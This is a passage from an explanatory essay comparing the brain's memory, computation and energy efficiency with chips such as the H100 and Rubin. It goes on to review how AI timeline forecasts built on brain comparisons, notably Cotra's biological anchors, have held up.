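Estimates of the brain's memory differ even more than estimates of its computation for the same tasks. Most multiply the number of synapses by the information each one stores. At 4.7 bits per synapse, this gave the 58 to 580 terabytes in the first section. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* rounds up to 1,000 terabytes. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* uses 7.5 million terabytes (7.5 exabytes). Other studies that Carlsmith cites suggest that a synapse stores one bit or less, which would reduce the synapse-based totals by a factor of five or more.

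Byrnes argues that the knowledge in an adult brain would fit into about 10 gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He supposes that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores knowledge that large language models also contain, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. Based on the size of such models in 2022, he thinks this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits, so the whole cortex would hold about 10^11 bits, or a little over 10 gigabytes. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount, and Byrnes suspects that even 100 bits a second is too high.

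Byrnes's explanation for why a brain would use 1,000 synapses to store one bit is that synapses also do the computing. If a thousand calculations need the same piece of information, the brain may need it in a thousand places. For example, the visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small columns that each handle a tiny part of the view, and each has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas an artificial network can learn this once and use the same weights across the whole image.

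In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books would take about 3 gigabytes when compressed, and Peek also knew phone books, which compress less well. Byrnes also conceded that he had confused how much a brain knows with how much capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of tentative ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong. Similarly, training a large network and then compressing it often works better than training a small one from the start.

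The AI researcher Jacob Cannell objected that a system that stores its knowledge more compactly may need more computation to use it. Byrnes replied with a comparison to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Running GPT-3 once and updating its weights takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the whole cortex does 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would do ten times as much computation during a 0.3-second thought. So GPT-3 seems to store its knowledge compactly without needing extra computation. But this assumes that one pass through GPT-3 achieves about as much as one human thought, which is hard to judge.

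The difference affects cost, because 58 terabytes would need 725 H100s, while 10 gigabytes would fit easily on one and 100 gigabytes would fit on two. A gaming card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. It might not have to, since people often need reminding of things they know, which suggests that most of a person's memory is inactive at any moment. Byrnes's correction about learning weakens the memory argument when applied to machines that must keep learning on the job, because they would need the spare capacity as well as the knowledge. He lists the memory argument among the points he is most likely to have wrong, and accepts that if it fails, an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes.

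### Whether FLOP/s is the right unit

Asking how many FLOP/s a brain does is a bit like asking how many bricks a steel bridge contains. Carlsmith instead asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to match the brain's performance on tasks, much as one could ask how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that carries the same traffic. The answer depends on the tasks, on how closely the machine must imitate the brain's methods, and on which programs people can find, so no single number of FLOP/s is "equivalent" to a brain.

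FLOP/s also leaves out memory and communication, and a computer can trade one resource for another. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the connections at every step, which took far more arithmetic. Someone with more memory would have reported a lower number of FLOP/s for the same simulated brain.

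Memory bandwidth and delays in communication between processors often limit large simulations more than arithmetic does. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found these were the main bottlenecks for simulating both simple and detailed neurons. Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, does about 42,400 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. A computer can therefore reach the FLOP/s that an estimate calls for and still be unable to run the model the estimate is based on.

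## How close chips can come to the brain's energy efficiency

One Rubin chip, NVIDIA's current model, draws roughly 100 times as much power as a brain. Operations per joule is a fairer measure because it accounts for how much computing each does with that power, and the estimates in the previous section can be used to calculate a rough figure for the brain. The Landauer limit, the least energy it takes to erase a bit, also helps in judging how much more efficient chips could become.

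### The least energy a bit can cost

The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this limit in 1961. It applies to steps that lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both input bits are 1. When it outputs 0, you can't tell which of the other three combinations went in. Physical laws don't let information vanish, so what the gate loses passes into its surroundings as heat. Losing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature.

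A machine that held its bits with so little energy would make constant mistakes, because heat also jostles the parts that store them. The chance that heat flips a bit behind an energy barrier *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). When *E* is the Landauer limit, this formula gives one half. *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell's essay on the physics of brains and chips, uses about one electronvolt for reliable bits, some 50 times the limit. At room temperature, the formula then gives less than one error in 10^16 switches.

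The table compares the brain and two NVIDIA chips with the limit. NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet lists Rubin's speed as 35 quadrillion operations a second at 4 bits and 4 quadrillion at 16 bits. Rubin's power is the 1,800 to 2,300 watts given earlier. The H100 figure comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study by the research group Epoch. Each figure for the brain is a different estimate of its computation divided by its power use of 20 watts.

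| | Operations per joule | Femtojoules per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 700 | 230 million |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 450–575 | 150–190 million |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | 51–66 | 17–22 million |
| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | 2,000 | 670 million |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | 20 | 7 million |
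| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | 0.2 | 70,000 |
| Brain at 10^21 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^19 | 0.00002 | 7 |

If Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, the brain is only about three times as efficient as Rubin computing at 4-bit precision, which is close to a synapse's. If his lowest estimate is right, Rubin is 30 to 40 times more efficient than the brain, and if his highest is, the brain is about 300 times more efficient than Rubin. The chip figures assume full speed, which chips rarely reach.

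The last row is hard to believe as a description of what neurons do. It would mean that the brain performs each operation with the minimum energy needed to erase seven bits, although it has to pump thousands of ions back across a membrane after a spike. An estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s makes more sense as the computing power needed to simulate a brain in great detail.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

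To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge or discharge the wire, which takes about *CV*² of energy, where *C* is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and *V* is the voltage. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so at 0.7 volts, sending a bit one centimetre takes about 1,000 femtojoules.

Ho and colleagues list how much energy recent chips typically use. A 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while sending a single bit across the chip takes 600 and reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Smaller transistors make this imbalance worse because they need less energy to switch, while the capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

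NVIDIA's June data sheet lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, though the company's product page now lists 19.2. At 5,000 femtojoules per bit, reading at the lower rate would take about 770 watts, a third or more of the chip's power. Rubin's newer memory probably uses somewhat less energy per bit. Fetching one 4-bit weight would take as much energy as 300 to 400 of Rubin's 4-bit operations, so only programs that use each weight many times per fetch can reach the efficiency in the table.

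Brains also use more energy for communication than for computing. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert attribute 0.1 of the brain's commonly quoted 20 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts, 35 times as much, to long-distance communication. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* mentions another sign of this burden, the large volume of white matter, which consists mostly of axons linking distant regions.

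But the brain sends much less data over long distances than a chip simulating it would. Cannell imagines a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, simulating a brain-sized network whose weights total 10^15 bits. The GPU's memory is about 3 centimetres from its arithmetic units, and he estimates that reading every weight once would take 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. In a brain, the weights stay at the synapses and only the neurons' outputs travel. He estimates that this is about 10,000 times more efficient, which would reduce the 300 kilowatts to 30 watts.

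Running many copies of a model on the same chips spreads the cost of memory. It also saves much of the energy used to move weights from memory, because the chips can fetch each weight once and use it for every copy.

### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

Cannell thinks evolution has left little room to improve the brain's energy efficiency. He estimates the least energy that any ordinary machine would need for the brain's wiring and synapses, then compares it with what the brain uses.

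Cannell models the brain's wiring as chains of segments about a nanometre long. Passing a bit through each segment takes as much energy as one reliable bit operation, which adds up to about 100 femtojoules per millimetre. The brain's axons and dendrites have a total length of about a million kilometres, and Cannell assumes they carry an average of 10 bits a second. Reliable signalling would then take about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors.

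Cannell assumes that each spike arriving at a synapse triggers something like one analogue multiplication. An analogue device represents a number by how many charged particles cross it, and random variation in that count limits its precision. He calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, the brain's 10^14 or more synaptic operations a second would need 0.1 to 1 watt.

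Together these come to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's actual power to be 10 watts and concludes that the brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for its size. He also thinks this explains why neurons are slow. The same circuit running 1,000 times faster would use 10 kilowatts, and the heat would destroy it.

He cares about this because it affects how much chips could improve after AI matches the brain. If brains were a million times less efficient than physics allows, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after that, or improve much faster if AI designed them. If brains are near the limit, matching them would use up most of the improvement that ordinary chips have left.

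The synapse calculation depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits. The number of particles quadruples with every extra bit, so synapses with the 4.7 bits estimated earlier would need about a hundredth of the energy. Cannell replies that synapses vary in precision, and that the most precise ones account for most of the average energy use. That is plausible, but to show this he would need to know how many synapses are that precise.

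### Whether a wire has to waste energy

Cannell was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit on energy efficiency. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, rejects his conclusion, and much of the dispute that followed was about wires. Moving a bit erases nothing, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for it. A superconducting wire or a beam of light might use far less energy than Cannell considers possible. A smaller brain would also need shorter wires. On this view, Cannell mistook the present limits of engineering and evolution for a law of physics.

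In the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which include the brain and the computers people know how to build. Irreversible computers lose the energy in a bit whenever they change the bit. Reversible ones would recover most of that energy, but it is uncertain whether they will ever be practical at room temperature. He considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, because the wavelength of light is about 1,000 times that of an electron, and he considers superconductors even less practical.

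Cannell's figure is for machines whose wires waste energy along their whole length, while his critics ask what physics would allow any machine to do, so they could both be right. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, complained that the rebuttal had been weakened to the claim that exotic reversible computers might beat Cannell's limits. Cannell's caution about such machines has some support. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, says statistical physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

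Even for ordinary wires, Cannell's figure is probably not a minimum. Steven Byrnes disputed it in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, though he didn't think the answer mattered directly for the dangers of AI. With today's capacitance and voltage, the formula in Ho and colleagues' study gives 98 femtojoules per millimetre, almost exactly Cannell's 100. But at 0.1 volts, the lowest voltage they consider realistic, the same wire would take 2 femtojoules. If it also had the best capacitance they think possible, it would take 0.2. A chip might never reach both of these values, but the physics of ordinary wires allows less than 100.

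Estimates based on information also put the brain much further from Landauer's limit. Levy and Calvert calculated that neural computation falls short of the ideal by a factor of 10^8. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, and cites biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Cannell gets a much smaller gap by counting a precise multiplication at every synapse as necessary work. If a machine could get the same result with fewer or cruder multiplications, some of that work would be unnecessary.

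### How much better conventional chips can get

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu asked how energy-efficient a chip could become without a radical change in technology. They considered digital chips that represent bits with electric charge, discard the energy of each bit, and keep memory separate from arithmetic, as almost every processor on sale does.

Ho and colleagues added up the energy each 4-bit operation uses to switch transistors and charge wires. (Leakage from idle transistors was negligible.) A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation, so each operation takes at least 30 switches. Real chips also need control circuits. If all of an H100's transistors served its 16-bit arithmetic, there would be 148,000 for each operation completed per clock tick. Allowing for the chip's other functions, Ho and colleagues estimated that the overhead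 is roughly a factor of ten over the simplest multiplier. They therefore considered a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, each using between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules.

For the wires, they used the formula from the previous pages with a range for each quantity:

energy = capacitance per metre × length of wire × number of wires × voltage²

The average wire could be between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, and the voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Drawing values at random from all these ranges many times gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the H100. The uncertainty is large, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction.

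This is fairly close to Cannell's view that the GPUs of 2021 were one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limits. It also means that conventional chips could probably become more energy-efficient than the brain. At the central estimate of the limit, a 20-watt chip would do about 9 × 10^16 operations a second, which is nearly 100 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain and about equal to the top of his range.

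Progress towards this limit has been slow since 2023. The efficiency of GPUs had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate the 200-fold improvement would take 21 years. The same trend would have brought a 2.2-fold gain from 2023 to 2026, but at 16 bits, Rubin does only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100. It does four times as many operations per second, but it has about four times as many transistors and draws 2.6 to 3.3 times as much power.

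The gain looks much larger when the precision also changes. Rubin performs 11 to 14 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the H100 performs 16-bit operations. But Ho and colleagues expected the move from 16 bits to 4 to cut the energy per operation by a factor of 16 on its own, because the work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of bits. On Rubin, that move raises operations per joule by less than a factor of nine. The chip's efficiency would still have to rise 240 to 310 times to reach their central estimate of the limit for 4-bit arithmetic, so by this measure nearly all of the room for improvement remains.

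### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks most of that room for improvement is out of reach. He developed some of the methods that let AI run on low-precision numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that forecasters treat computation as abstract when it is a physical process. Useful computing requires moving information to where the arithmetic happens, and smaller transistors help with the arithmetic much more than with the movement. Chipmakers could easily build a chip that performs 10 quintillion operations a second, he writes, but they could not supply it with data fast enough to make that speed useful.

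According to Dettmers, GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added one-time improvements: 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks few such improvements remain. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack would still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

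He combines this with a claim that steady AI progress takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, companies could get steady progress at a roughly steady cost. Without those improvements, the cost has to grow exponentially, and in December 2025 he thought there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". His conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of AGI, which has to do economically useful physical work, and he expects robots to have limited effects because data about the physical world is so expensive to collect. He still considers AI useful, and a month later he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

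Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that recent training runs used only about 20% of their chips' rated arithmetic, that running finished models often uses less than 10%, and that better software could recover much of the rest. Fu also argues that models lag behind the hardware. Those in use in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet reflect what clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips could do.

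Going from 20% to full use would multiply the useful computing by five, but this gain can happen only once, and some jobs can't reach full use. When a language model generates text, memory usually limits its speed, so SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* recommends measuring how much of the chip's memory bandwidth it uses rather than how much of the arithmetic capacity. If the chip is already reading weights as fast as it can, the only ways to use more of its arithmetic capacity are to apply each weight it reads to more users' requests at once or to change the model.

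The same page gives an example that supports Fu. Software improvements raised the output of one AMD chip running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro by a factor of 110.5 in 26 days. The first software presumably ran the new model very badly, so a gain this large is not to be expected every month. But the example shows that a chip's early performance can be far below what it can achieve with better software.

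Dettmers and Fu appeared together on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026. By then they disagreed less about whether AI was useful than about how much further performance could improve. Dettmers stressed the time and energy needed to move data between memory and processor, while Fu stressed the capacity that existing systems waste.

### How the two views fared in 2026

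Rubin, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell, fits Dettmers's account of the hardware fairly well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin's 4-bit speed is five times Blackwell's for running models and 3.5 times for training them. The fivefold figure is higher partly because it uses Rubin's "sparse" rating, which includes operations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. The ordinary rating of 35 quadrillion operations per second gives the 3.5-fold gain. The improvement at 16 bits is much smaller, and precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1.

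Memory bandwidth did improve. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) calculates that Rubin has 2.74 times as much as Blackwell Ultra, its immediate predecessor, or about 2.4 times as much with the reduced specification. This matters more than the headline speed because data movement is the main constraint in Dettmers's argument. NVIDIA says that a full rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack, in a comparison using one model under favourable conditions. That much more output per megawatt is hard to describe as no meaningful improvement, although it doesn't refute Dettmers, who expected gains from racks in 2026.

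Dettmers could be right about transistors and wires but wrong about AI, because companies may be able to make progress without more efficient GPUs by using better training methods to get more out of each operation. He partly allowed for this when he warned that software advances might turn large hardware investments into a liability. His two years of scaling run until December 2027, and we can't tell from Rubin's specifications whether scaling will stop by then.

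### Analogue and brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips, which copy some features of the brain's design, are designed to use less energy moving data. They keep memory beside the circuits that use it and mostly send signals only when something changes. Ho and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to chips that compute inside their memory or use analogue signals, so such chips might eventually exceed it.

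Measurements on single parts are encouraging. Sarpeshkar's electronic cochlea analysed sound with perhaps 10 to 25 times the power of the living one. Murmann considers a few femtojoules per 4-bit operation feasible for an analogue array. Rubin uses a higher figure, 51 to 66 femtojoules, but it covers a complete chip, including memory and control circuits, while Murmann's covers only the array.

A whole neuromorphic system is harder to make efficient than its computation alone. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (2013) explains that a design can fit its power budget for computation and still exceed it once the power for sending spikes and reading memory is included. The savings also depend on the task. A chip that is idle between events saves much more energy when listening for a rare sound than when running a large language model, where most of the units involved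 in each step are busy.

Living neurons in a dish would avoid the need to imitate biology, and in principle they could be as efficient as a brain. So far people have built only small circuits from them. A fair comparison would also count the equipment that keeps the cells warm, feeds them, and carries signals in and out. That equipment could easily use far more power than the neurons.

### A data centre can use more than 20 watts

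A company can keep buying power as long as the work is worth more than the electricity and the chips. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a chip like the H100. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run one at full power for five years would cost about $3,000, while the chip itself sold for $30,000. Doubling the chip's energy efficiency would save about 5% of the combined cost.

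NVIDIA's figures for a whole site give a rough estimate of the electricity needed for a brain's worth of computing. The company says that 100 megawatts can supply 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip including cooling and other equipment, and that the chips can together do 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations a second. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site's electricity costs $10,000 an hour. The table assumes that programs use 20% of the rated speed, as in the training runs Fu mentions. The last column repeats the calculation for chips at Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit, without cooling.

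| Computation for one brain (FLOP/s) | Brains per 100-megawatt site | Electricity per brain-hour, Rubin | Electricity per brain-hour, at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 | 280,000 | $0.04 | $0.0001 |
| 10^17 | 2,800 | $3.60 | $0.01 |
| 10^20 | 2.8 | $3,600 | $11 |
| 10^21 | 0.28 | $36,000 | $106 |

Across Carlsmith's main range, up to 10^17 FLOP/s, electricity is already affordable compared with the wage of a $25-an-hour worker, even though Rubin may be much less efficient than a brain. At 10^20 FLOP/s, electricity would be affordable only if chips came close to the limit. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, even those chips would cost too much to run unless programs used several times more of their capacity.

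A large gap in efficiency could still slow AI down, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. If matching one brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, matching a million brains with Rubin chips would need about 36 gigawatts, as much as several dozen large power stations produce. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, it would need 360 megawatts.

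## How forecasts built on brain comparisons have fared

For almost forty years, forecasters have predicted when human-level AI will arrive by calculating when enough computing power to match a brain will become affordable. They estimate how many FLOP/s that takes and assume that computers improve at a steady rate. Some of the predicted dates have passed, and others are close enough to judge.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

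Hans Moravec, the roboticist who scaled up from the retina, made such a forecast in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. As Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec put the brain at 10^13 operations a second, expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. (Carlsmith's literature review lists Moravec's figure as 10^14, but a factor of ten is only a few years of hardware progress.)

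The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. Yudkowsky dates its arrival to 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator could already do about 4 × 10^13 operations a second in 2004. The AI did not arrive with it. Supercomputers in 2010 were good at simulating the weather, but nobody knew how to make one do an office job.

In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. The hardware missed this target. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and did at most 4 × 10^15 operations a second, so $1,000 bought about 1.3 × 10^14, roughly 1/150 of what he predicted. Gaming cards were better value but still fell well short. Yet by then language models running in data centres could write essays and computer programs, so AI had made much of its progress before Kurzweil's $1,000 computer existed. By contrast,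 a computer as powerful as Moravec's estimate of the brain had arrived long before the AI.

Moravec's calculation left out training. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years. The date in a forecast that counts only the computation needed to run a mind will therefore be much too early, unless somebody can write the program by hand.

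### A childhood in FLOP

Ajeya Cotra tried to fix this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked how much computation it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train a "transformative" model, one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She then asked when somebody could afford it. Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so she used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors.

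The simplest is the computation a brain does while growing up. Cotra supposes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from birth to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The answer depends directly on the brain estimate. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

The table compares the 10^24 figure with the compute used to train actual models. The PaLM figure comes from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022). The figures for OpenAI's later models are outside estimates because OpenAI doesn't publish its own.

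| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Human lifetimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| GPT-4.5 (early 2025) | More than 10^26 | More than 100 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5 × 10^25 | 50 |
| Largest runs of late 2026, extrapolated | About 10^27 | About 1,000 |

The last row assumes that the largest training runs have kept growing at the recent rate of 3.6-fold a year. This is physically plausible, because a site of about 360 megawatts could do 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if its Rubin chips did 16-bit arithmetic at 20% of their rated speed.

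AI companies therefore passed the computation of a human childhood in about 2022, but none of them produced a transformative model by doing so. Cotra had expected this. She thought 10^24 was far too low and raised the anchor by a factor of 1,000, partly because models already needed much more data than a person gets in a lifetime. She also compared technology with nature. Human products typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make, and training a model is more like making a brain than running one. Babies may also be born with useful expectations, for example about faces, that a model would have to learn.

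This gave a median of 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then ruled out amounts of computation that companies could easily have bought already, because they would have bought them if the result were that valuable. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP. The largest training runs are now within about a factor of ten of that, and they use much better algorithms than those of 2020. AI has not yet changed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, so even the adjusted anchor looks somewhat low. This isn't decisive, because the anchor puts half of its probability above the median, some of it far above.

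### Larger anchors

Cotra gave only 5% of the weight to the lifetime anchor. Most of the weight went to three "neural network" anchors, which use the brain only to decide how big the model should be. The model would use 10^16 FLOP to process as much as a person does in a second, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for engineers being worse designers than evolution. It would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters if it resembled other neural networks. She estimated how much training data it would need by extrapolating from how data requirements had grown with size in smaller networks.

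The biggest uncertainty is what she calls the effective horizon length: how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. In Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the horizon for playing a slot machine is about a second, while for starting a company it might be ten years. Cotra's short-horizon anchor has a median of 32 seconds. With roughly 3 × 10^13 training examples of that length, the computation is:

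10^16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds × 3 × 10^13 examples ≈ 10^31 FLOP

Her medium horizon is about nine hours, which multiplies the computation needed for training by thousands, and her long horizon is about a year, which multiplies it by millions. Nobody knew in 2020 which horizon was right. A model might learn to write a novel by learning to write good sentences, or it might have to write whole novels and learn from how good they were.

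The genome anchor assumes that researchers could find a compact recipe for a mind, as evolution did. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so the anchor gives the recipe 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one per byte. If each parameter needs one training example, and judging an example takes five years of experience, training takes about 10^33 FLOP. Cotra was sceptical because nobody knew how to build a model that does millions of operations with each parameter. She also calculated that if the recipe were this easy to find, a couple of million dollars would already have paid for a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person.

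The evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumes that this period lasted 10^16 seconds and that an average of 10^21 animals were alive at once, each doing about as much computation as a tiny worm, or 10^4 FLOP/s. The total is 10^41 FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of this figure and offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

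| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime, after adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest, mainly because the anchors are based on different assumptions about what corresponds to training. All but the evolution anchor use the same estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

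### From FLOP to a date

Cotra used three trends to convert these amounts into dates. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's economy.

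In a simplified example, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so a training run at the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion. By 2045, better algorithms and hardware would each have halved the cost about ten times, which together would cut it by a factor of about a million, to roughly $290 billion. If the American economy grew by 3% a year, 1% of it would then be about $440 billion, enough to pay for the run.

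Cotra compared the range of possible requirements with what somebody could afford in each year. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. She thought the method was too optimistic about the next few years, because it ignores obstacles such as regulation, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when people would probably have found other routes. She described the numbers as "very much in flux" when she released them in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

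The forecast date seemed fairly robust. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed economic growth and hardware progress, and sped up algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of these changes offset others, so the test didn't show how much a large error in just one of them could shift the median.

### Yudkowsky's objection

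Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to forecast AGI by comparing computers with brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. That comparison is obviously useless because brains and chips use electricity in completely different ways. We don't know how brains use computation, or how the first AGI will, but he argues that if we did, the differences would probably look just as large, so we should already expect to learn very little from comparing FLOPs.

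Yudkowsky adds that AGI needs less computation the more its designers know, though nobody can say how much less. He is confident that a good enough designer could match a person with less computation than the brain usefully does. Neurons fire so slowly that anything people do at a glance can take no more than about 100 steps in a row, while a chip can do billions in a second. A chip can also imitate the brain's parallel work by doing one piece at a time, but a slow parallel machine generally can't reproduce a fast sequence of steps.

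Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were mainly meant as loose upper limits. By the time somebody could afford to train a brain-sized model by brute force, somebody would probably have succeeded, either that way or more cheaply. This argument requires only that people be not much worse than evolution at turning computation into intelligence, not that machines use computation as brains do. Karnofsky said he would also take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as its power use grew and there were no better measure. Computation has such a record, since models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it in training.

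Yudkowsky replied that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. That prediction was wrong, although developers have changed their training methods as well as using more computation. He was right that the anchors can't pinpoint a date, because the forecast depends so heavily on which anchor you choose. The anchors are more useful as upper limits, but the highest ones are so high that they rule out almost nothing.

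### Why the 2050s now look too late

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander returned to her forecast and asked why the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He used John Crox's assessment of a later version of Cotra's model, with measurements from 2020 to 2025.

Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The raw computation companies used grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than she had assumed, partly because training runs got longer. Her larger error was about algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, while she had assumed 1.3 times.

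Cotra had said that she had researched this part least. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it is a harder and less well-defined goal. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that progress is instead slower on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where people have already made the obvious improvements. In 2022, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn had corrected this input in the right direction by assuming that efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, but a threefold gain each year means doubling in less than eight months.

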